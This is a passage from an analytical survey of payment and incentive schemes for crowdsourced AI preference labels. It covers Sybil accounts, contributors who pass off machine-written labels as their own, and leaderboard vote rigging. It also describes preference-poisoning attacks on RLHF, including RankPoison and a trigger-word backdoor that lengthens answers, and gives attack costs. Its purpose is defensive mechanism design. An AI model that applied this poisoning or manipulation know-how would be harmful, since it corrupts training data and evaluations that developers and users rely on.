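Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, ask whether Shapley payments also give contributors a reason to submit their real data. They define the value of a group's data as

v(S) = ln(probability of the hidden test set, given the group's data) − ln(probability of the test set without it)

When contributors are paid for how much they improve the model, one who expects the others to be honest provably earns the most on average by being honest too. This result requires that contributors don't know the test set and that they agree on a statistical model that correctly describes both their own data and the test data. The proof covers Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty about every parameter, and assumes that nobody enters under several names.

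In experiments with three contributors, one of them tried holding back half the data, mislabelling some of it, submitting it in triplicate, adding made-up examples and blurring the inputs. Honest data earned more than any of these when the test set was clean. With enough noise in the test answers, holding data back or mislabelling it sometimes paid better, because a less certain model did better on the noisy test.

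Preference labels could easily have this problem. Suppose contributors choose answer A 80% of the time, but the people who labelled the test set chose it only 70% of the time. A model trained on the contributors' labels is then too confident in A for the test set. Adding random labels pulls its prediction towards 50%, which lowers the test loss until they make up a third of the data. Up to that point, a contributor who guessed would be paid for a real, measurable improvement.

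### Who decides what counts as better?

In the bounty scheme, the provider owns the test set and therefore decides which preferences earn money. Suppose 70% of the test labels favour short answers and the model currently gives short and long answers even odds. A vote for a short answer lowers the loss, and a vote for a long one raises it by the same amount. People who honestly prefer long answers lose money, while a guesser roughly breaks even before fees. People who prefer long answers can see this from the sample of revealed test data in time to leave or start voting for short answers.

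The owner also has many less visible choices. Diehl and Wilson (2025) show in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that reasonable changes to how a platform scores its models can move large amounts of credit between contributors, even when the final model stays the same. One such choice is how to treat very small groups, whose data may not be enough to train a useful model. A widely used software package ignores groups of fewer than five examples by default.

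Suppose the platform in the example with Maya and Tom decides that one person's labels are never enough to train on, and gives every group of one a value of zero. The final model and its loss don't change, but Maya's and Tom's Shapley payments fall from $38.33 to $28.33 each. The guesser's rises from −$6.67 to $13.33, because adding the guesser to a group of one now makes the group large enough to count. Diehl and Wilson also describe methods that need little computation and that a dishonest platform could use to search for whichever defensible rule favours its preferred contributors.

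*Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) points out that if contributors can name a price, paying them their leave-one-out or Shapley values gives them a reason to misstate their costs.

Sim and colleagues propose a version without an owner. The platform splits everybody's data into a training part and a test part, and values each person's training part by how well it does on everyone else's test parts. People can't raise their own payments by tailoring their test data, but a dishonest person can lower other people's payments. The majority also replaces the owner in determining what counts as an improvement, so people with minority tastes fare no better than under peer prediction.

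A platform can defend its test set by showing the evidence when questions have a correct answer, such as whether a program runs. For questions of taste, it could keep a separate test set for each declared preference, so that people who like long answers, for example, are paid for improving a model meant for readers like them. Each group would need enough labels to have a measurable effect, and the platform would have to replace its test sets regularly because the bounty scheme reveals them at the end of every round. At 25 cents a label, a test set of 10,000 comparisons costs $2,500, not counting training data.

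## Do the schemes survive many accounts and machine-written answers?

The calculations so far assume a guesser with one account who tosses a coin. But one person can open many accounts and coordinate their answers so that they support each other, and a language model can choose between two answers for a fraction of a cent.

### Accounts that agree with each other

In a Sybil attack, an attacker uses many accounts to pass as many people. Accounts can be very easy to create. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

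Extra accounts weaken any limit that applies per account. Yupp capped payouts at $50 a month, so someone with 100 undetected accounts could have withdrawn $5,000 a month. Extra accounts can also earn money under peer prediction. Suppose an attacker tosses one coin for each pair and has every account submit the result. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement on unrelated pairs, two of these accounts average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points when the platform compares them with each other, but zero when it compares them with an honest contributor.

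If the platform picks the other contributor at random, the attacker's income depends on k, the attacker's share of all labels. The attacker averages 0.5 × k points, and an honest contributor averages 0.125 × (1 − k). The table gives the profit per label in cents at $1.60 per point, with the usual 5 cents in transaction costs and 10 cents of effort for honest work.

| Attacker's share of labels | Attacker | Honest contributor |
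|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| 5% | −1 | +4 |
| 10% | +3 | +3 |
| 25% | +15 | 0 |

Without random assignment, an attacker who could pair the accounts only with each other would make 75 cents a label. Random assignment is therefore a strong defence on a large platform. It is much weaker in a small pool, such as the contributors who read a particular language, where a few busy accounts may supply a tenth of the labels.

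A platform can also compare each report with several others. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, do this for customers who rate a service as good or bad. They prove that payments can deter lying even if one person controls every report except one. They set the payments so that the attacker's accounts together earn more when their reports better predict the one honest report. The attacker predicts it best by reporting how many of the accounts really had a good experience.

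Such payments can be very expensive. In 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 reports each, the cost rose exponentially once one person controlled more than half of the reports. The designer also has to know how often good and bad services please their customers, and roughly how many accounts the attacker has. The model fits preference labels badly because it assumes that each account has its own experience of the service, whereas someone who reads a pair of answers has one opinion of the pair, however many accounts they use.

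### Taking a larger share of a fund

Some platforms divide a fixed fund among everyone who takes part, and then every additional account takes money from the others. Sendros and colleagues give a formula for the attacker's share in federated learning, where each participant gets a quality score between 0 and 100. With n honest participants and K attacking accounts,

share with public scores = K × Q_s / (n × Q_h + K × Q_s)

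share with hidden scores = K / (n + K)

where Q_s is the score of the attacking accounts and Q_h the average honest score. In the hidden version, participants use a cryptographic proof to show that their score is above a threshold without revealing it. Everyone above the threshold then gets the same payment. Sendros and colleagues calculate the shares for 20 honest participants who average about 75 points and an attacker whose accounts score 50, just enough to pass.

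| Attacking accounts | Public scores | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 25.4% | 33.3% |

(An average of exactly 75 would give 3.2% and 25.0%, so the 75 is probably rounded.) Opening nine more accounts helps the attacker far more than hiding the scores does. The formulas assume each account puts down the same stake. If an attacker with hidden scores instead divides one stake among ten accounts, the total payment stays the same, because the contract pays in proportion to the stake. This rule favours wealthier participants, as in AIArena.

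They also simulated 30 participants training a model to recognise handwritten digits. Five of them (16.7%) submitted noise, empty updates or old updates. These five received 10.3% of the tokens when scores were public, but 24.5% when scores were hidden.

A flaw in the scores caused much of the damage. The score measured how closely an update resembled the average of all updates, including itself. Honest updates shrank near the end of training while the noise stayed as large, so the noise came to dominate the average. In the last four rounds of one run, only noise passed the threshold, so the people submitting it collected every token.

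A platform can make the same mistake with preference labels. Suppose three people label each pair, and the platform pays everyone who sides with the majority of the three. A coin-tosser working with two honest contributors is in the majority 69% of the time instead of 50%, because the coin decides the result whenever the other two disagree. Someone who holds two of the three accounts can always get paid by giving the same label from both. The platform should leave a contributor's own label out of the comparison, along with labels from any account it suspects belongs to the same person.

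### Copied data

Shapley payments, which reward contributors for improving the model, are vulnerable to copying. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example with two sellers whose data are interchangeable, so each earns half the money. If one of them submits the same data again through another account, that seller's share rises to two thirds and the honest seller's falls to one third, even though the model hasn't improved.

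The same thing happens with Maya and Tom from the earlier example. Without the guesser, each lowers the test loss by 0.06 alone and both together lower it by 0.08, so they earn $40 each. If Maya submits her labels a second time and the copy doesn't change the trained model, her two accounts earn $46.67 and Tom earns $33.33. As she adds more copies, her total pay approaches $60 and his approaches $20.

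A guesser gains nothing by copying worthless labels, but can copy Maya's if the platform makes them public, as often happens on a blockchain. Maya and the guesser would then get $23.33 each. A leave-one-out payment would give them both nothing, because removing either copy alone wouldn't make the model worse.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested data copying on images of handwritten digits. One party contributed images of 0 and 8, and the other contributed images of 2 and 8, then resubmitted them up to four times. When payments depended on model accuracy, the copier's combined Shapley value rose with each copy, but a different measure of value removed this gain.

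Changing the weights in the Shapley formula can also help. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) notes that the platform usually can't see who has copied or how often, so its payment rule has to work without that information. The paper proposes a version of the Shapley value under which copying can't raise the copier's total payment, and shows that the Banzhaf value has the same property. Under the Banzhaf value, Maya earns $40 whether she makes no copies or one, and less if she makes more. But one copy still cuts Tom's payment from $40 to $30, so a malicious competitor could hurt him at no cost beyond the fees.

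Copying is easiest on platforms where contributors bring their own prompts. A platform that assigns pairs to accounts can avoid giving several accounts the same set, and can keep labels secret until everyone has submitted theirs.

### What an extra account costs

An attacker can abandon accounts with bad records and keep opening new ones until one gets a good record by luck. A guesser passes the test with 30 gold questions and a pass mark of 20 about 5% of the time. If accounts cost $5 each, the attacker needs about 20, or $100, plus $30 in transaction costs for the test answers. If the platform then trusts the successful account and stops checking it, the attacker makes 35 cents a label and recovers the $130 after about 370 labels. That takes about half an hour at five seconds a label, so a platform has to keep testing accounts after they qualify.

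Requiring a deposit for each account makes a Sybil attack more expensive. Larin, Nikitin and Firsov (2024) simulated this in *Self-Supervised Inference of Agents in Trustless Environments*, for a network designed by their company, Fortytwo. AI agents in the network answer requests and rank each other's answers. Every agent buys a ticket, and the agent with the best answer wins most of the reward and part of the losers' ticket money. They varied the network from 10 to 500 agents and the ticket price from 0 to 2 tokens, with a reward of 20 tokens. They conclude that a ticket costing 1% of the reward is enough to make a Sybil attack unprofitable, even in a moderately sized network.

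The conclusion depends on how many accounts the attacker has and how often they win, but neither is stated. If all agents are equally likely to win, a ticket brings in an average of 20/N tokens in a network of N agents, ignoring the losers' ticket money. The break-even price is then 1% of the reward with 100 agents, but 10% with 10 agents. Honest agents would break even at the same price, before paying for their computing. So tickets, like deposits, separate attackers from honest agents only if the attackers' answers win less often.

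Their random assignment of reviewers is more useful for preference data. The network uses a hard-to-predict number to pick about a third of the other agents to rank each answer. The agents also keep their answers and rankings encrypted until everyone has submitted, which prevents copying.

Charging for accounts has a similar problem to charging for tickets. Suppose a platform limits each account to 200 labels, and an attacker wants to supply 10% of 100,000 labels, which takes 50 accounts. At 3 cents a label, from the table above, the attacker makes $300, so a charge of $6 per account eliminates the profit. But an honest contributor also makes 3 cents a label, and the charge takes all of it. The platform needs to close the attacker's accounts while letting honest people keep working on theirs.

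*Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) offers more support for small charges. It studies communities whose members earn an internal currency by doing jobs for each other. An extra account gives its owner more chances of being picked for a job, but even a modest charge for the account can make it a net loss, unless the owner gets to earn much less often than they want to spend.

Identity checks limit the number of accounts. With one account per person, the attacker would have to recruit 49 other people or buy access to their accounts, and either would probably cost more than $6 per person. However, somebody has to carry out the checks, and token networks are often trying to avoid relying on anyone for that. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that a reputation system can't simultaneously cover every kind of contribution, work without a trusted party and resist Sybil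 attacks. A computer can verify that someone has stored a file, for example, but not that someone has thought about two poems.

Nasrulin and colleagues limit what fake accounts can gain instead of trying to exclude them. In their system, reputation comes from other members' feedback and fades as it passes from one account to the next, so a long chain of fake accounts adds little. The aim is to keep the reputation an attacker gains from fake accounts below a fixed multiple of what the attacker earned through real work. A platform that can tolerate some waste could accept this if the multiple is small.

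### How often do paid contributors use a language model?

Unlike coin tosses, labels from a language model don't look random in the long run, and many paid contributors already use one for other work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025. They recorded copying and pasting, and asked people at the end whether they had used AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected AI use by 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. Most earlier estimates they cite fall between about 20% and 46%.

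Of the Mechanical Turk participants, 40.8% also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. One person or group may have run several accounts, although unrelated people can share a network too. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, so a good record on the platform did little to prevent this behaviour.

Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a language model, and they looked for its use only in written answers. People may behave differently when they only have to click on one of two answers. In the survey, only 67.4% of the suspected users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all the chatbots that the researchers tried answered it correctly. Some people had probably used a chatbot for the writing and then clicked through the choices without reading them. On a preference task, the same people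 might guess.

Copying a prompt and two long answers into a chatbot for every label is also tedious. An AI agent that operates the browser removes that work. The researchers found no participants using one in summer 2025. When they tried three agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to fill in surveys meant for people. A contributor who writes a simple program to query a model would avoid these refusals.

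Speed is a poor way to catch these contributors, because the suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of 606 seconds, compared with 372), though the difference could be due to chance. Asking people to explain some of their choices in writing would give a platform text to examine. When the researchers asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use. This is encouraging, but the basic version had only four suspected users.

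### What a machine-written label earns

If a comparison takes 1,000 tokens and a model costs $1 per million tokens, a label costs a tenth of a cent. If the model's labels match the majority as often as an honest contributor's do, no deposit can make honest work pay better, because both pass equally often and only the honest contributor has to make an effort. With the 40-cent payment and deposit from the earlier example, the honest contributor makes 5 cents a label and the person using the model makes about 15. If the model matches the majority on 90% of pairs, its user earns about 27 cents a label under either the deposit or Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

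Gold questions do little to deter machine-written answers, because they usually have clear answers that a model can get right. Under double or nothing, a contributor whose model gets 90% of them right earns more than twice as much as a careful person who gets 75% right. Random assignment also offers little protection, because contributors who use the same model agree on nearly every pair even if they have never met.

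Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that even an older model, GPT-4, could earn well. Across 10,461 preference pairs, each labelled by two ordinary contributors and two experts, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than the two experts' labels were to each other.

### Paying for what the model doesn't know

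To avoid paying for machine-written labels, Zhang and colleagues have the platform label the pairs with its own language model. Their score still adds agreement with a peer on one pair and subtracts agreement on another, but it now uses only two pairs that the platform's model labeled the same way. Someone who submits exactly the model's labels therefore gives the same answer on both pairs. A peer is equally likely to match that answer on each pair, so the score averages zero.

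Honest people still score above zero, because they tend to notice the same mistakes by the model. If honest contributors side with the majority 75% of the time and the model does so with probability m, an honest label averages

0.5 × m × (1 − m)

provided that the model's errors are unrelated to people's. At m = 50%, this is the familiar 0.125 points. At 90% it is 0.045, so the platform has to pay $3.33 per point instead of $1.20 just to cover an honest contributor's effort and fees. At 99% it would have to pay about $30. Human judgement becomes harder to reward as the model gets closer to it.

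To test whether the score could detect cheats, the researchers replaced some contributors in the preference dataset with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often a real contributor scored higher than a simulated cheat, where 50% is no better than chance. Their method averaged 85%, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods.

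This is good enough to decide whose work to inspect, but a platform that docked pay on the score alone would punish many honest people. The test also used models that are now old and treated every original contributor as honest. The method works best when the platform correctly guesses which model the cheats use. When the guess was wrong, the cheats' labels often stayed clearly related to human labels. The researchers suggest calculating the score with several models and using each contributor's lowest result. If the cheats all use different models, or if there are few of them, older methods can work just as well.

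### Planting mistakes

Some platforms openly give annotators an AI model's suggestion to check. Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* why paying for correct answers then stops working as the AI improves. Checking changes the answer only when the AI is wrong. If a check takes effort worth 10 cents and catches every mistake, the platform has to pay at least $1 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at least $10 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The platform has to pay this amount on nearly every task.

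They prove that every rule based only on accuracy, including gold questions and comparisons between contributors, has this problem. Better-designed rules can slow the growth in payments, but payments still grow without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

Their remedy is for the platform to deliberately show a wrong suggestion on, say, 5% of tasks and pay a bonus only when the annotator corrects it. A $2 bonus then makes checking worth 10 cents per task, however accurate the AI normally is. The average bonus is also 10 cents, instead of the $10 the platform would otherwise have to pay.

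Planting a suggestion works only if the platform supplies the AI, because contributors who secretly use their own chatbot never see it. Yin and colleagues mention selecting tasks that the AI gets wrong as a less satisfactory alternative. For preference labels, these would be pairs where careful people agree on one answer but popular models choose the other. Such pairs will probably be harder to find for better models, and different chatbots may get different pairs wrong.

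### Are these labels any worse?

A good model's label may be more accurate than a tired person's, and many developers use AI judges on purpose. For questions of fact, contributors who secretly use a good model may improve the dataset. But if a language model produces a fifth of the labels in a $50,000 order for 100,000, the developer spends $10,000 on labels it could have generated for $20.

Questions of taste are a bigger problem. On a pair where 70% of people prefer answer A, a model that always gives the same label can't represent both groups. If a fifth of all labels come from this model, A's support rises to 76% when the model picks A and falls to 56% when it picks B. Random labels would have lowered it to 66%. Unlike random labels, machine labels can also change which answer is ahead. If the model picks B, B takes the lead once the model supplies more than about 29% of the labels.

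Such errors follow a pattern wherever the chatbot consistently favors one kind of answer, such as longer ones. A model trained on this feedback could learn that pattern and apply it elsewhere, as in the experiments by Cho and colleagues. Adding contributors wouldn't correct the pattern if they all consulted the same chatbot.

In the drone survey, people were asked how drone operators should handle their data. Of those who apparently wrote their own answers, 29.6% wanted it deleted, compared with 11.1% of the suspected AI users. A company that relied on the suspected AI answers would have underestimated how many of its customers wanted their data deleted. Those answers mentioned more topics but were more similar to each other.

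Developers can use machine labels safely for some purposes if they know which labels came from machines. They can check those labels against people's choices or exclude them from questions of taste. When contributors pass machine labels off as their own, the developer may unknowingly use them as the human standard for judging the next model.

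## What if the attacker gains from a changed model?

A payment scheme can deter guessers because they only want the payment. A saboteur also gains from changing the model. For instance, a company may want a shopping assistant to stop recommending a competitor's product, or a campaigner may want a chatbot to withhold information about vaccines.

### Adding the outside gain

Let B be what the changed model is worth to the saboteur, and N the number of labels it takes to change it. With the payment w, deposit d, transaction cost f, effort e and acceptance a from before, the profit from the whole attack is

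profit = B + N × [a × w − (1 − a) × d − f − e]

The scheme deters the saboteur only if the expected loss on the N labels exceeds B. (If the attack may fail, B is the gain multiplied by the chance of success.)

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, and reversing 300 of them is enough to change the model. The payment and the deposit are 40 cents per label, the transaction cost is 5 cents, and the effort is negligible. If the platform rejects all 300 labels, the attacker loses 45 cents on each, or $135 in total. The attack is therefore worthwhile for anyone who values the result at more than $135. If the 300 labels are on close pairs, about half pass and earn the payment, so the total loss is $15.

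The saboteur can also earn the money back by labeling honestly. An honest contributor makes 5 cents a label under these rules, so 2,700 honest labels would cover the loss from the 300 bad ones and give the account a respectable record.

To deter someone who would gain $10,000, the platform would have to make each of the 300 labels cost the attacker more than $33, which takes a deposit of about $33. Honest contributors, whose labels fail 25% of the time, would then need a payment of about $11.30 to break even. This wouldn't cost the platform more on average, because lost deposits would cover the higher payments. But after 100 labels, which take $10 worth of effort, an honest contributor would typically be about $190 ahead or behind, a gamble few people would accept.

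The other payment schemes have a similar weakness. A saboteur who cares only about vaccines can answer everything else honestly and pass nearly all the gold questions. If the platform pays for improvement on a test set with few comparisons about vaccines, the bad labels hardly lower the payment.

### Why a saboteur doesn't toss coins

Random labels are a poor way to produce a specific change in the model, because they don't consistently favour one kind of answer. An attacker who chooses the labels can make them all favour the same kind.

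The Bradley-Terry formula gives the effect of reversing one label. In the earlier example with a score gap of 2, replacing a vote for A with a vote for B shifts the push by 0.12 + 0.88 = 1, and the shift is 1 for any gap. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* applies this to a reward model that gives fixed weights to an answer's features, such as its length. In that model, each reversed label shifts the push by the difference between the two answers' features at every stage of training.

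Suppose honest people don't care about length, and each reversed label pushes the model by one unit towards longer or shorter answers. A saboteur who reverses 100 labels in favour of longer answers gets a push of 100. Someone who labels 100 pairs at random reverses about 50 of them, some towards longer answers and some towards shorter ones, so the net push is typically about 7. They would need about 20,000 random labels to get a typical push of 100, and half the time the push would favour shorter answers.

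The saboteur has less control over the result with a separate reward model than with DPO, because the final answers also depend on the tuning algorithm and the penalty for moving away from the original model.

### How few labels are enough?

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested attackers who could reverse a limited number of labels but couldn't change the answers. The attackers wanted the reward model to score certain outcomes above or below the alternatives. The tests covered language-model safety, simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations.

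In the most extreme case, the safety training of LLaMA-7B, reversing 0.3% of the labels gave attackers a success rate of about 100%. In many other cases, they had to reverse 1% to 10% of the labels for a similar result. The changed reward model also significantly affected language models tuned with it.

By contrast, when Cho and colleagues reversed 20% of labels at random, DPO's accuracy barely changed. The two results measure different things, since a model can keep its overall accuracy and still give wrong answers on one subject. Wu and colleagues use the drop in overall accuracy to judge how noticeable an attack is. Their 2024 results come from a small model that was already a year old, so the percentages aren't estimates for current models.

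In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead tried to make a language model write longer answers, so that it would cost more to run. Their method, RankPoison, selects which preferences to reverse. It lengthened the answers without harming the model's safety training. In another test, the answers became longer only when the question contained a trigger word, an effect a developer could easily miss.

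In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask how few labels an attacker has to reverse to reach a given target. They start with a reward model that has n fixed features and learns from N comparisons. If N is much larger than n, many different sets of reversed labels produce exactly the same reward model. For example, if length is the only feature, reversing ten labels on pairs that differ by 10 words has the same effect as reversing one label on a pair that differs by 100 words. An attacker can therefore look for the smallest set that has the same effect.

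The proof gives limits for the size of this set. Take any attack that reaches the target, and list how much it changes the label of each comparison. Then remove the part of these changes that has no effect on the reward model, and call what remains c, with one number for each comparison. The attacker needs at least

(sum of the squares of c) / (largest absolute value in c)

reversed labels. The sum of the absolute values of c is always enough, provided that it doesn't push any label's probability below 0 or above 1. If c is 0.5 for 400 comparisons, 0.1 for 2,000 and zero for the rest, the minimum is between 240 and 400. In simulations, the two limits differed by a factor of three to four.

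These limits assume an attacker who knows the dataset and the reward model's features, and who can change a label by a fraction. A real attacker has to round to whole labels, which weakens the effect.

Kusaka and colleagues simulated random flips only as a target for selected flips to imitate. They reversed each label with a probability of 10%, trained a reward model, and looked for a smaller set of selected flips that would give the same model. Selection reduced the number of flips needed once there were about five times as many comparisons as features, and the reduction grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. It grew more slowly when RankPoison had selected the original flips. So an attacker can produce even the changes that random flips happen to cause with fewer flips, by selecting which labels to reverse.

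They also trained real language models with DPO after RankPoison had reversed 5% of the labels, then repeated the training with a reduced set. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of the same model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset | Model | Extra length, 5% reversed | Extra length, reduced set | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% | 13.4% |
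| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% | 30.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% | 20.0% |

The attack clearly works, but using fewer labels weakened it on HH-RLHF. The reduced sets saved 20% to 30% of the labels, but the extra length fell by 19% to 51%, so simply reversing fewer labels might have done about as well. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the savings were smaller, but the attack lost little or none of its effect. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 comparisons, the method saved no labels because the models had more features than there were training comparisons.

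An attacker would still need thousands of labels for this goal. On HH-RLHF, 5% is 8,040 labels, and the reduced sets contain at least 5,600. At a loss of 45 cents per label, the attacker would lose $2,500 to $3,600, a small sum for a competitor who wants to double someone's computing bill.

### The price of a place on a leaderboard

Researchers have worked out the costs in more detail for leaderboards, where companies have an obvious reason to cheat. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used about 1.7 million real votes to simulate attacks on Chatbot Arena. The site hides the models' names until a visitor has voted, but the researchers could recognise a target model from its answers more than 95% of the time. Their simulated attacker submits prompts, votes for or against the target when it appears, and otherwise abstains.

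| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A few hundred votes, about 0.04% of the total, can change which model ranks first. The attacker has to submit many more prompts than that, because the site picks the models at random and the target rarely appears.

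An attacker can also move the target model's score by voting on matches between other models, because a model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula depends on the scores of its opponents. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who chooses every vote with this in mind. With 20,000 new votes, and assuming the attacker always recognises the models, the target rose by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only on the target's own matches.

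Their study includes random votes for comparison. When the target never appeared in the new matches, random votes lowered it by three places, while selected votes raised it by five or six. Random voting was also worse than abstaining for an attacker who voted for the target whenever it did appear. In one test, the target rose three places when that attacker voted at random on the other matches and five when the attacker skipped them.

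The 2025 leaderboard study also gives a formula for what an attack costs:

cost = (number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of learning to recognise the target

An action is a prompt or a vote, and the number of accounts the attacker needs depends on how many actions the site allows per account. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing. The remaining cost is for learning to recognise the target, which the researchers estimate at no more than $440.

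The next table applies the formula to the 45,000 prompts that move a model from second to first. The $5 account price and the limits are assumptions, because the study doesn't give totals for these defences.

| Defence | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | $440 |
| Login, 200 prompts per account | $1,565 |
| Login, 20 prompts per account | $11,690 |
| Site ignores votes on reused prompts | $99,000 |

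The last defence is expensive for the attacker because recognising the target costs about $2.20 per new prompt. However, companies are the most likely to want a better rank, and they can recognise their own models much more cheaply, for example by hiding a watermark in the text. Even $99,000 is only a fifth of the cost of a small contract for professional labels.

Requiring logins burdens attackers more than honest visitors, who need only one account and usually already have an email address or phone number. But logins may put off people who prefer to stay anonymous, which would change whose opinions the leaderboard reflects. A low limit on prompts would also affect the most enthusiastic honest visitors.

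A site can also look for suspicious voting. Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the simplest attacker's gain. Comparing each account's votes with those of typical visitors also caught some attackers, but worked much less well against those who mixed in ordinary votes. To counter this, the 2025 leaderboard study suggests publishing a slightly wrong ranking, so that attackers who copy it to look ordinary give themselves away, though honest readers would then get the wrong ranking too.

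Min and colleagues also tried discarding surprising votes. If earlier votes gave one model more than a 70% chance of winning a match, the site ignored any vote for the other. Selected votes still raised the target by six or seven places. This filter would also seriously harm honest voting, because it deletes every vote for the underdog in a lopsided match and makes the favourite look unbeatable.

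These were all simulations. Chatbot Arena's developers, who worked on the 2025 leaderboard study, said they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. The site already limited how fast people could vote and blocked suspected bots, and it was adding logins. According to the study, no defence can stop an attacker with enough money to hire real people.

### Charging for influence

Economists have long proposed charging people who sway a joint decision for the harm their influence does to everyone else. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups that share one language model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider then tunes the language model to maximize the groups' total benefit minus a penalty for moving away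 from the original model.

Without charges, groups can gain by exaggerating. A group that mildly dislikes long answers can claim to find them worthless, and the provider will then tune the model further towards short ones. Sun and colleagues prove that some lie of this kind pays in nearly all situations. They therefore charge each group

charge = (others' benefit from the model trained without this group) − (others' benefit from the actual model)

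Both terms include the penalty for moving away from the original model, but the following example leaves it out. A hospital can choose between a model that writes short answers and one that writes long ones.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | $30 | $90 |
| All other departments | $90 | $50 |
| Total | $120 | $140 |

The hospital chooses long answers. Without cardiology it would have chosen short ones, which are worth $40 more to the other departments, so cardiology pays $40. Suppose long answers were worth only $60 to cardiology. If it reported that honestly, the hospital would choose short answers, which are worth $30 to cardiology, and cardiology would pay nothing. If it claimed $90 instead, it would get long answers but pay $40 for them, leaving it with $20, which is $10 less than it would get by being honest.

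The researchers proved that honesty is the best choice for a group, whatever the other groups report. They also tested the charge with Llama-2-7b on two pairs of conflicting goals, such as harmless versus funny answers. Exaggerating a group's size or preferences improved the model for that group, but in every case the higher charge cost more than the improvement was worth.

An outside gain becomes part of what the model is worth to the group. If a drug company secretly offered the cardiologists $50 for long answers, which are worth $60 to them, they would accept and pay the $40 charge. The charge deters a saboteur only if the harm to the other groups exceeds the saboteur's gain. The charge also leaves out harm to anyone who doesn't report, such as patients, unless the departments include that harm in their preferences.

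The proof assumes that each attacker submits one report and can pay. Suppose cardiology enters under two names and claims under each to value long answers at $100 more than short ones. The hospital would then choose long answers even if either report were removed, so neither report changes the decision and cardiology pays nothing. Entering twice would be easy in a crowd that anyone can join.

The method is also designed for people who buy influence over a model, not for people who sell labels. A platform could subtract the charge from each contributor's payment, but it would have to train an extra model for each one. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing models saved during the main training avoids the extra training but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Training each extra model only briefly keeps the guarantee, but the charge can then be negative, so the provider may have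 to pay some groups. Neither shortcut would make it practical to measure the effect of one person's 50 labels among 100,000.

### Limiting influence without payments

A developer can instead choose a training method under which lying doesn't help. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method *strategyproof* if a contributor does at least as well by labeling honestly as by labeling any other way, whatever everyone else does. Existing methods are not strategyproof, as an example with two contributors shows. Ann cares only about friendliness and Ben only about detail.

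| | Friendliness | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0 |

If both are honest, model A has the higher total, 1 versus 0.75, and the developer chooses it. Ann prefers B, and she can get it by pretending to dislike detail as much as she likes friendliness, which lowers her reported score for A from 0.5 to zero. Model A's total falls to 0.5, and B wins with 0.75. Ann gains 0.25, and Ben loses 0.5.

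Strategyproof methods prevent such lies, but with k contributors there are always situations in which the chosen model gives people at most 1/k of the average benefit they could have had. This is true however many labels are collected. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one person decide or only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose one of ten people decides, and slightly prefers a model that the other nine find worthless to one that all ten like. The average benefit is then about a tenth of what it could have been. If there are only two fixed options, both may be useless to everybody.

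The researchers avoid this result by adding the assumption that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's answers independently. Their method estimates how much weight each contributor gives to each feature and uses the median weight instead of the average. Suppose five people give length the weights −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both the average and the median are 1. If the last person claims 53 instead of 3, the average jumps to 11, but the median stays at 1.

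The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer must estimate the weights from a limited number of labels. The most a contributor can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per person, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Each person's pairs must also cover every kind of answer the developer could tune the model to give, because a lie could push the model in any direction.

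The loss to everyone, compared with the best possible model, is at most about

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

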